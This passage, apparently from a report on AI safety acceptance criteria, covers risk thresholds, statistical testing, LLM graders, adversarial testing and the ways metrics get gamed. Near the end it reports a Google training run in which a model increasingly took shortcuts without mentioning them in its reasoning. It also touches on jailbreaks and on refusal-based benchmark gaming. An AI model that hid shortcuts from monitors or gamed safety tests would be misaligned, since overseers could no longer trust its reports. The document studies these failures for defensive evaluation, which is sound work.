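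A provider that compares its software with a doctor still has to decide whether the benchmark is an average dermatologist or the best one. The required accuracy also depends on the software's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think that software replacing a dermatologist's yearly check-ups should outperform the dermatologist, while software that only supports family doctors could be less accurate. The comparison may also have no clear winner. If the software finds 95% of melanomas and the dermatologist 90%, but the software refers twice as many healthy people, the hospital again has to weigh missed melanomas against unnecessary referrals.

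European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Once the EU adopts such a standard, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the duty it covers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe procedures, such as how to choose and validate a metric, and to leave the value judgements to providers and ultimately to enforcement agencies. They expect this because European standards bodies usually avoid such judgements and experts have not agreed on acceptable error rates across so many uses. China's chatbot standard shows that a standards body can publish a pass mark, but that is easier for one type of product than for everything from exam grading to medical scanners.

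A provider should therefore expect to justify the threshold it chooses. The Act already requires it to list its metrics, explain why they are appropriate, and report accuracy for the groups of people on whom it intends the system to be used.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The Coal Mines Act 1911 imposed a duty on British mine owners that sounds absolute. They had to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach. In that case, decided in 1949, the Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion"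 to the risk.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Unlike an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, ALARP can require a company to adopt a measure that costs more than it is worth, and the larger the risk, the larger the excess cost it can require.

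The table applies the test to a fictional chatbot that reveals personal data 50 times a year. The company values each disclosure it prevents at £10,000. Costs are net of savings such as fewer complaints, in line with HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*.

| Further measure | Net yearly cost | Disclosures prevented | Value of prevention | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on answers | £20,000 | 40 | £400,000 | 0.05 |
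| Second filter and spot checks | £100,000 | 5 | £50,000 | 2 |
| Human review of every answer | £5 million | 4 | £40,000 | 125 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify only the first filter. ALARP would probably require the second measure too, but the company could argue that the third is grossly disproportionate. The threshold would then be about five disclosures a year, and the company would record why it stopped there.

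In most cases nobody does this arithmetic. Instead, HSE compares an employer's precautions with good practice, which it settles in discussion with employers, unions and specialists. A stricter standard at a few companies does not bind the rest until HSE recognises it as good practice. AI has little recognised good practice so far, so AI teams will need the arithmetic more often than factory operators do.

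A team can use this reasoning to set an engineering target, but it is a legal defence only where the law allows it. The mining statute made an exception for what was not reasonably practicable, whereas the Delaney Clause had no such exception and the courts refused to add one. Courts in different countries also differ in how literally they read absolute wording. When Britain defended its wording against a European challenge, HSE pointed out that some other member states write safety law in absolute terms and let their courts apply it flexibly. A company that faces an absolute mandate in several countries may need a different threshold in each.

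### Acceptance criteria for the most advanced models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

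Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition, requires a company to define measurable risk tiers for each main risk. The tiers must be based on what the model can do and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method works. It must also add a safety margin in case its tests understated the model's abilities, the model improves later or users get around the safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

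The company chooses its own level of acceptable risk. According to CSET, the code is valuable because the company sets its criteria in advance, so it can't quietly relax them when it wants to release a model. This protection is weaker if the criteria are vague, and the code lets a company estimate risk in words such as "moderate".

Company frameworks contain few numbers that could serve as a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. The scores cover only what companies published, so a company would get no credit for stricter internal limits.

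Frameworks from 2026 contain some figures, but most don't describe acceptable risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as severe harm, but gives no maximum acceptable probability. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for related reasons. These figures show when stronger protections are due. For the protections themselves, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

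The clearest exception was xAI (2025), which set two numerical conditions for deployment in December 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to keep their dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Even at a rate of one in 20, someone who made 14 independent attempts would probably get at least one restricted answer. AI Lab Watch also objected, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, that xAI did not say whether the rate included attempts to trick the model. The framework that replaced it in June 2026 has neither number. Instead, xAI (2026) reviews risk tiers and safety margins and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

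*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) proposes expected harm as a common unit. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without the AI model. Suppose that without the model, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million. If the model raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the total is $180 million, so the model adds $80 million. A regulator could set a limit on this added harm for every company.

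The inputs are not good enough for that yet. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose many of the other values themselves for illustration. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

### Zero tolerance as a response rule

Companies often label some categories of content "zero tolerance", especially sexual images of children. A failure rate of zero is no more achievable for these categories than for any other. Teams can make the label workable by applying it to their response, so that every confirmed case triggers a fix.

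Suppose an image generator produces 60 million pictures in a quarter and reviewers confirm that 12 are sexual images of real people who did not consent. A team that looked only at the rate, one in five million, might do nothing. A response rule might require the team to block the method within four hours, find the cause within five working days and add variants of the request to the input filter's tests. The investigation might show that nine of the 12 users exploited the same gap.

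Parts of this approach already exist. OpenAI says its teams look for the root cause of each safety incident they investigate and then work on a longer-term solution. Anthropic (2026) describes plans to patch newly found jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and retrain its filters on them. Under the EU code, a serious incident or near miss can oblige a company to revisit its case for accepting a risk, even if the incident involved a similar model from another company.

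A team can meet a response rule every time because it controls its own deadlines. The rule also fits the EU's ban on sexual-image generators, which requires safeguards to correct known misuse. Under a duty of result, however, each of the 12 images could still be a breach.

The rule covers only the cases that someone finds, so a team could meet it by not looking. The specification should therefore set a minimum amount of searching, such as a fixed number of outputs for reviewers to check each week. It should also require the team to count repeat cases with the same cause, since these show that a fix was too narrow. The rule applies only after a violation, so the team still needs a pass mark for release.

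### The objection to stating a number

Any threshold above zero permits some harm. Someone whose medical history a chatbot revealed will not be comforted that the company stayed within its limit, and the limit proves that the company expected such cases. Some people also object to weighing harms against benefits at all. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that putting a relative weight on a missed melanoma assumes that a patient's death can be traded against a health service's efficiency, which is ethically controversial.

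The best reply comes from Stelling and colleagues, who argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can hardly examine it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise describes companies' risk thresholds as "often implicit" in decisions such as restricting access or delaying a release. Under the cost rule, every cut-off for a filter also implies a ratio between the weights of the two kinds of error. A hospital that declines to put a weight on a missed melanoma still sets one when it chooses which patients to refer.

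A stated number also makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its standard. Critics could attack xAI's limit of one in 20 because it was public, and anyone who compares the two frameworks can see that xAI has dropped it. A company that had always relied on overall judgement could have relaxed its standard as much without outsiders noticing.

The reply is weaker against the worry that a company will stop improving once it meets its number. ALARP partly addresses this, because an employer must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A specification can set the number as a ceiling and apply ALARP below it. If a company allows itself 50 disclosures a year and has 40, it has met its threshold, but it should still adopt a cheap fix that would prevent 30 of them.

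## Designing the acceptance test

A threshold limits a system's true failure rate, but a team sees only the failures that occur in a test. How far the test's failure rate can be from the true rate depends on the number of questions, where they come from, how many failures the rule allows and who grades the answers.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a chatbot answers n test questions without a violation. If its true violation rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

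| Clean answers in a row | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

A chatbot that produces no violations in a test of 1,000 typical questions could still produce 30,000 a day if it gives ten million answers a day.

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before chatbots. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion. An observer who knows only that a system has run for some period without failing should give it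 a 50% chance of running equally long again before it fails. By the same reasoning, a chatbot with 1,000 clean answers has an even chance of giving another 1,000, but only a 1% chance of giving another 100,000. A stronger claim requires evidence from outside the test, such as a proof about the design.

Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft because they produce answers quickly and cheaply. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. They also wrote that the earlier paper had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, as was commonly believed, because the limit depends on the system and the budget. They added that longer tests make other doubts more important, such as whether the procedure that checks each answer is trustworthy. A team that pays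 for three million chatbot answers therefore also needs a procedure it can trust to grade them.

### Who bears the risk of a wrong result

Most pass rules allow some failures. In one of the Chinese checks, a model passes if no more than 100 of 1,000 sampled answers are unsafe. A model with a true failure rate of 11% on such questions passes about one time in six, and one with a true rate of 9% fails about one time in eight.

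Butler and Finelli call these two mistakes alpha errors, which reject a good system, and beta errors, which accept a bad one. An alpha error hurts the supplier by delaying the launch, while a beta error hurts the public. If a team allows more failures in the test, alpha errors become less likely and beta errors more likely. The table shows how often a model would pass under three versions of a 10% limit.

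| Failures allowed in 1,000 | What the rule requires | True rate 8% | 9% | 11% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | To pass, 95% confidence that the rate is below 10% | 70% | 27% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 | To pass, no more than 10% in the sample | 99% | 88% | 17% | 3% |
| 116 | To fail, 95% confidence that the rate is above 10% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 75% | 37% |

The Chinese rule is the middle row, which splits the risk roughly evenly between passing a model that exceeds the limit and failing one that meets it. A team under an absolute mandate has reason to prefer the first row, because such a mandate usually leaves the firm to explain its failures. But under the first row, a model with a true failure rate of 9%, which is within the limit, fails the test almost three times out of four. A larger sample reduces both risks. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 failures allowed, models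 at 9% and 11% would each get the wrong result less than one time in 1,000.

The Chinese refusal checks use only 300 questions each, so a 5% limit allows 15 failures. To show with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 5%, a model could fail no more than eight questions. For a 95% chance of passing this stricter test, a supplier's model would need a true failure rate of about 1.5%.

A test that allows no violations needs the smallest sample, but it often fails systems that meet the limit. To show that a violation rate is below 0.1%, 3,000 answers without a violation are enough. But a model with half that rate would have a 78% chance of failing, because a single violation in the 3,000 answers is enough to fail it. If the team wants to pass that model 95% of the time, and a model at 0.1% only 5% of the time, it needs about 31,500 answers and can allow 22 violations. The wider the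 gap between the rate the team will accept and the rate it expects its system to achieve, the fewer answers it needs, so a supplier that can build a much better system than required can use a much shorter test.

The rule also has to limit the number of attempts. A model with a true rate of 11% has a 17% chance of passing the Chinese check on a single attempt, but a 60% chance of passing at least once if its developer can try five times with fresh questions.

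### When the grader makes mistakes

Few teams can pay people to read 31,500 answers, so many teams often use another language model to grade them. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's answers break the rule, and the grader catches 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of safe answers (its specificity). In 10,000 answers, it will flag nine of the ten violations and about 100 safe answers, giving a measured violation rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A platform's filter has the same problem when violations are rare.

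Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0109 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%. This grader reports too many violations when the true rate is below about 9% and too few when it is above. If the true rate were 10%, the Chinese limit, it would report 9.9%, so a provider testing against that limit could skip the correction. A team with a target of 0.1% can't, because the grader would report 1.09% for a system that meets the target exactly.

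The team has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Let r be the reported rate and v the corrected one, from n test answers. Let s₁ be the sensitivity, measured on m₁ violations, and s₀ the specificity, measured on m₀ safe answers. Then

variance of v = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − v)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + v² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

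and the 95% margin of error is roughly twice the square root of the variance. (Lee and colleagues add adjustments for small samples.) With 10,000 test answers, 1,000 labelled safe answers and 100 labelled violations, the margin in the example is 0.7 percentage points. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8%, which is useless for checking a 0.1% target. About 90% of the variance comes from the labelled safe answers. To bring the margin down to 0.1 points, the team would need about 100,000 labelled safe answers and 100,000 test answers.

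When violations are rare, having people review every answer the grader flags takes much less work. In the example, they would read 109 answers and confirm nine violations. The team would then correct only for the violations the grader missed, dividing nine by its sensitivity of 0.9 to get ten.

Current graders vary widely in quality. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures this quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect grader scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. Two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded maths and biology answers from two smaller models, and their scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. The correction formula divides by this score, so at 0.09 it magnifies any error in the reported rate elevenfold.

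The same grader can also be much better at judging one model than another. As a grader, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler measured a grader on one model and used the result to correct both models' scores, the less accurate model came out ahead with high confidence in one subject. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot should therefore have people label a sample of answers from each version.

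Exam answers differ from unlawful content, and stronger graders exist. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of questions that people find easy, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each answer with a reference. Claude Fable 5.2 then audited the answers marked wrong and found only 3% of them possibly right. That is a good result, but nobody audited the answers marked right in the same way, and in a test for violations, passing a bad answer is usually worse than failing a good one.

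The correction also assumes that human labels are correct, but people can disagree about them, as the raters in Anthropic's test of political even-handedness did. A team measuring something this contested needs a written procedure for settling disputed labels before it calculates sensitivity.

### Real traffic or adversarial prompts

A failure rate applies to a particular population of questions. Littlewood and Strigini explain that tests can predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of real inputs, and that results from one environment do not carry over to another. They consider stress testing software more useful for finding faults than for measuring dependability.

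For a chatbot, the representative test is a random sample of answers from real conversations. If reviewers find two violations in 10,000 sampled answers, the estimated rate is 0.02%, with a 95% range from about 0.002% to 0.07%. The team can multiply these rates by the number of answers per day and compare the results with its threshold.

Suppose hired testers stress-test the chatbot with 500 adversarial prompts designed to make it defame someone, and 40 of them work. The 8% success rate depends on the testers' skill and patience, and is almost useless for estimating how often users will see defamation. If different testers succeed 12% of the time on the next version, the model may have got worse or the testers may have been better. The 40 successful prompts are still valuable, because each one shows the team a problem to fix that a traffic sample would probably have missed.

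Each method also has a weakness. A traffic sample reflects past users, so it can miss new methods that attackers adopt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

The acceptance criterion can include both a traffic sample and an adversarial test. For the traffic sample, it sets a maximum rate of violations. For the adversarial test, it sets a fixed amount of effort, such as 200 hours by testers who did not build the system, and requires the team to fix every serious weakness they find before release. A new product has no traffic, so its first sample has to come from a small trial or a similar product, and the team should repeat the measurement soon after launch.

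### Related questions and repeated tries

The rule of three assumes independent answers, but teams often lengthen a test by rewording its questions. If a model mishandles one version of a question, it is more likely to mishandle the others, so the extra versions add less evidence than new questions would. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the total number of questions, counting every version, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between failures on them.

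Kelly and colleagues measured this correlation on a benchmark of 136 families of four closely related prompts, and found a ρ between 0.09 and 0.20 for the 12 best models. In that range, 1,000 questions in families of four give as much information as 625 to 790 independent ones. With 20 versions of each question and a ρ of 0.20, they give only as much as about 210, and a test with no violations would put the violation rate below roughly 1.4%, instead of the 0.3% for 1,000 independent questions. Failures on unlawful content may be more closely correlated, since one trick for getting round a refusal often works on many requests, so a team should measure ρ on its own questions.

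Rewording is still worthwhile because it finds failures that a single version would miss. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which produced 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three versions produced 11 failures combined.

Language models also give different answers to the same question, so a test may need to run each prompt more than once. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times and calculated the chance that a model would get all four versions in a family right four times each, 16 correct answers in all. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their chance of getting all 16 right averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

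If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because failures cluster on particular prompts. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from prompts a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from prompts it failed only sometimes. This matters for repairs because a single run will expose a prompt that always fails but can easily miss one that fails occasionally.

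The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these scores do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. Consistency is a demanding standard for people too, since individual human testers answered 91% of the original questions correctly.

For a ban on unlawful content, the test should measure the chance of at least one violation in several tries, because users can ask again. If a prompt produces a violation one time in 50, a single run has a 2% chance of showing it and ten runs have an 18% chance. A team that can do 10,000 runs should use 10,000 different prompts once each to estimate the overall violation rate in traffic. If it wants to find prompts that fail only sometimes, it might instead run 500 risky ones 20 times each.

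### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A pass-or-fail count discards some of the information in repeated runs. Two prompts may both produce safe answers in a test, even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a violation and the other one in a billion. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast failures that a small test would miss.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" estimates the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, either by running the prompt many times or by calculating the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities grows as more prompts are tested, and its negative logarithm tends to shrink as a power law in the number of prompts. The paper fits this power law to the ten riskiest prompts and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

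Suppose the riskiest of ten prompts typically has a one-in-100-million chance of producing a violation, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. A hundredfold increase in prompts has halved the number of zeros in the odds, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will have a one-in-100 chance, and the riskiest of ten million a one-in-ten chance. A developer could therefore see no violations in a test of 1,000 prompts and still predict that some users will produce one fairly easily.

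One test of this forecasting method used Claude models from 2024 and prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

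Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but narrower than what a developer cares about. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers ran the prompts repeatedly and checked the answers for key information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for an acceptance criterion, since a forecast of one in 100,000 would be compatible with anything from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The method also depends on the pattern continuing beyond the data, and the researchers checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. A chatbot with ten million users who each ask one question a day would receive 10,000 times as many prompts on its first day as a 1,000-prompt test contains. The researchers also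 assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts, but attackers will try to make theirs different. A forecast is therefore better used as a warning than as proof of compliance. If the forecast failure rate is above the threshold, the developer has a good reason to delay the release even after a clean test.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of a system in one setting. The Standardization Administration of China requires a new safety assessment after each "important" model update, but smaller changes can matter too. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 reason less before answering, its score on the 16-answer measure fell from 68% to 35%. Gemini 4 Neon's score hardly changed, so a team can't predict without testing whether its own model is sensitive to such a change.

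A supplier may also make the change. During the same study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that rents a model should require notice of such changes in its contract and also do its own check of the version number.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, including a replacement by the supplier | The whole acceptance test, with new human labels for the grader |
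| New settings, instructions or filters, or a compressed copy of the model | The whole test, on the exact configuration that users will get |
| New language | A full sample in that language |
| New use or group of users | A new traffic sample from a limited trial |
| Fix for a known violation | New variants of the violation, plus a fresh general sample |
| No known change | Regular traffic samples, because users and attackers change |

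Languages need special care because an overall sample can hide failures in any one of them. The Chinese standard requires the question banks to cover every language a service supports. It sets a minimum number of questions for each risk but not for each language. If a provider divides 1,000 questions equally among 20 languages, each gets 50. Even if all 50 answers in Uyghur are safe, the violation rate in that language could be as high as 6%.

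Fixes need retesting because they can introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A change that stops a chatbot from revealing addresses might also make it refuse to give directions, and retesting only the original failure would not show this.

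Frequent model updates limit the evidence a team can accumulate. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen answers every week and find no violations for a year, the upper limit on the violation rate falls to about 0.006%. If the developer replaces the model every two months and the team restarts the count each time, the limit never gets below about 0.03%. To support a stricter claim, the team would have to check more answers each week, or the developer would have to update the model less often.

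## How the specification distorts what gets optimised, and how to detect it

A team that tests repeatedly also learns which changes raise the score, including some that help the system pass without making it safer. An acceptance criterion deliberately makes its metric a target, and measures tend to stop tracking their goals once they become targets (Goodhart's law).

### Six ways to pass without getting safer

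Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants by what breaks the link between the metric and the goal.

In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus some random error, so anyone who picks the highest score picks partly for luck. A developer who runs the Chinese safety test five times with fresh questions and submits the best result benefits from that luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because every inexact metric contains some error.

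The extremal variant occurs when a metric tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Among ordinary chatbots, a lower violation rate probably means a safer product. But a chatbot that refused every prompt would have the lowest rate and would earn the top grade in the AILuminate benchmark. Platforms over-remove content for the same reason.

In the causal variant, somebody changes the metric's value in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Facebook could have raised its proactive rate by making posts harder to report, even while removing less hate speech.

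In the adversarial variant, another party has its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant include "cobra effects" in this variant. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The agencies that coach models for China's filing test have a similar incentive, since their clients pay them for a pass.

Another common distortion in compliance work is to narrow the scope until the rule no longer applies. New York's hiring-audit law let each employer decide whether its tool was covered, and most of the employers that researchers checked had published no audit. A developer can similarly advertise a low epsilon by applying the privacy guarantee to short sequences of text instead of people.

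The choice of attributes and measures can also narrow a test's scope. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes analysts who add or drop protected attributes until a system looks fair, or who report only the fairness measures that it passes. Suppose a tool screens equal numbers of applicants from four groups and selects 50% of white men, 30% of white women, 30% of Black men and 50% of Black women. Its selection rate is then 40% for men, for women, for white applicants and for Black applicants. An analyst who reports sex and race separately can publish an impact ratio of 1.0 for each, although the ratio for white women and for Black men is 0.6.

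Narrowing the scope can be legitimate. If a company removes its chatbot's access to customers' addresses, a rule about addresses no longer applies to the chatbot, and the risk is also gone. Narrowing the scope is a distortion when the risky activity continues outside the boundary.

The other distortion is improving the record instead of the system. Some New York auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which gave the employer an audit report but no information about its tool. Something similar happened in a small training run at Google, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's safety report for Gemini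 4 Argon, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

### How luck picks the winner

A simple calculation illustrates the regressional variant. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a chatbot, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and tests each on 500 prompts. A version will have five violations on average, but by chance one may have eight and another two. The lowest count among the ten averages 1.9, so the best scorer's measured rate is about 0.4% on average, even though it is no safer than the other nine.

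If the limit is 0.5%, a version may have at most two violations in 500 prompts. If ten versions each have a true violation rate of 1%, each has a 12% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 73%. The table shows the average score of the best version at that true rate.

| Prompts per version | One version | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
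| 5,000 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A team that adjusts a filter's cut-off, its instructions and its training data can easily try a hundred versions. If the team keeps the version with the best score and reports that score, the result can mislead even if nobody intends to deceive.

When the versions' true rates differ, the winner is usually better than average, but by less than its score suggests. If the true rates are typically within 0.2 points of 1%, the best-scoring of ten versions will score about 0.3% on a 500-prompt test but have a true rate of about 0.9%. The team was still right to choose it, but should not promise 0.3%, which is only about a third of the true rate.

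*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the metric is the goal plus an error, and finds that the harm depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors follow a bell curve, choosing high scores does little harm. If enormous errors are rare but still more common than enormous differences in quality, it can happen that, among the very best scores, a higher one tends to mean a worse system. A system accidentally trained on the test questions would have an error of that kind. A near-perfect score is therefore a reason to look for a fault in the test.

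### Discrimination-hacking

Teams that work on "no bias" often search through many models, and American law gives them a reason to. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, an employer or lender can lose a case if a less discriminatory method would have served its purpose equally well. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) warns that such a search can find a model that looks fair in testing but not in use. The paper calls this discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, after p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until a result looks statistically significant. D-hacking can be deliberate or accidental.

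Their first experiment used Boston mortgage data and four common types of model, all trained with software meant to reduce the gap between men's and women's selection rates. For each type, the researchers randomly split the data into training and test sets ten times, each time training a model and measuring the gap on the test set. Logistic regression was the least fair type by a wide margin, with an average gap of 20 percentage points, but on its best split its gap was under seven points, which made it the fairest of the four.

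In a second experiment, the researchers tested what happens when a model is used in a new place. They trained and tested models on data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, then applied them to a more rural part of the region. The table shows the gap in percentage points for both experiments.

| Type of model | Average of ten splits | Logistic regression's best split | Suffolk County | More rural area |
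|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 30.6 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Logistic regression was correct 92.6% of the time on the lucky split, close to its average of 92.3%, so checking accuracy would not have revealed that the split was unusual. On a German credit dataset, logistic regression again had the worst average gap of the four models, at 9.2 points, but its gap on its best split was 0.8 points.

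Moving the models to a new place made all of them less fair and changed their ranking. In a further test with census data on income, the support vector machine had the smallest gap in California, at 3.3 points. In Tennessee its gap was 11.5 points, and two of the other three model types had smaller gaps.

These experiments show that a misleading result is easy to get, but not how often companies report one. Ten splits of two datasets are also too few to say how large the effect usually is. The problem still matters for the method of Hanson and colleagues, because whichever of the eight combinations their fictional bank picked would probably look better in the comparison than on new customers.

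### When compliance work becomes paperwork

The selection effect can mislead people trying to make a system safer. Research on organisations describes a slower distortion, in which the people responsible for a duty come to treat the documents about it as the duty itself.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman calls her account of this "legal endogeneity", because the law's meaning forms inside the organisations it regulates. The process starts with a vague law, such as a ban on discrimination. Employers respond with visible structures, such as written policies, grievance procedures and compliance officers. Their lawyers assure them that these structures offer protection, other employers copy them, and eventually judges take the structures as evidence that an employer obeyed the law. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that federal judges did this increasingly often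 as the structures became more common.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, examined whether judges' deference affected who won. They drew a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded how each judge treated 45 types of structure. A judge counted as deferring if they used a structure as evidence of non-discrimination without seriously examining whether it worked. Employers were much more likely to win outright when judges deferred, even after the researchers adjusted for the judge's politics, the type of claim and other factors.

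In one of their examples, from 2000, a woman accused her supervisor of harassment. Her employer's policy was for victims to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the man she accused. The court acknowledged the defect but ruled for the employer anyway, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

The statistics cannot fully separate cause from effect, because a judge who already favours the employer may mention its policies to support the decision, which would produce the same pattern. The study also stops in 1999 and covers only employment law. Numbers may still be useful. Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that hiring and promotion goals raised the number of women and minority managers when somebody held the organisation to them, while diversity training did little.

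The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied the theory to technology companies in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and executives at firms that sell compliance software, as well as on product demonstrations and trade literature. He concluded that "mere symbols of compliance", including toothless training and paper trails, were standing in for real protection. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, his later book, based on 125 interviews, describes companies that hire sincere, well-trained privacy staff but limit their influence and direct their work towards collecting more data.

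Habit is part of the explanation. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman argues that people who repeatedly fill in privacy assessments grow used to thinking that filling in documents *is* privacy law. He told the blog of TeachPrivacy, a privacy training company, that he blames corporate structures, not bad people. But one specialist quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) called it "a false conclusion" that the assessments aren't working.

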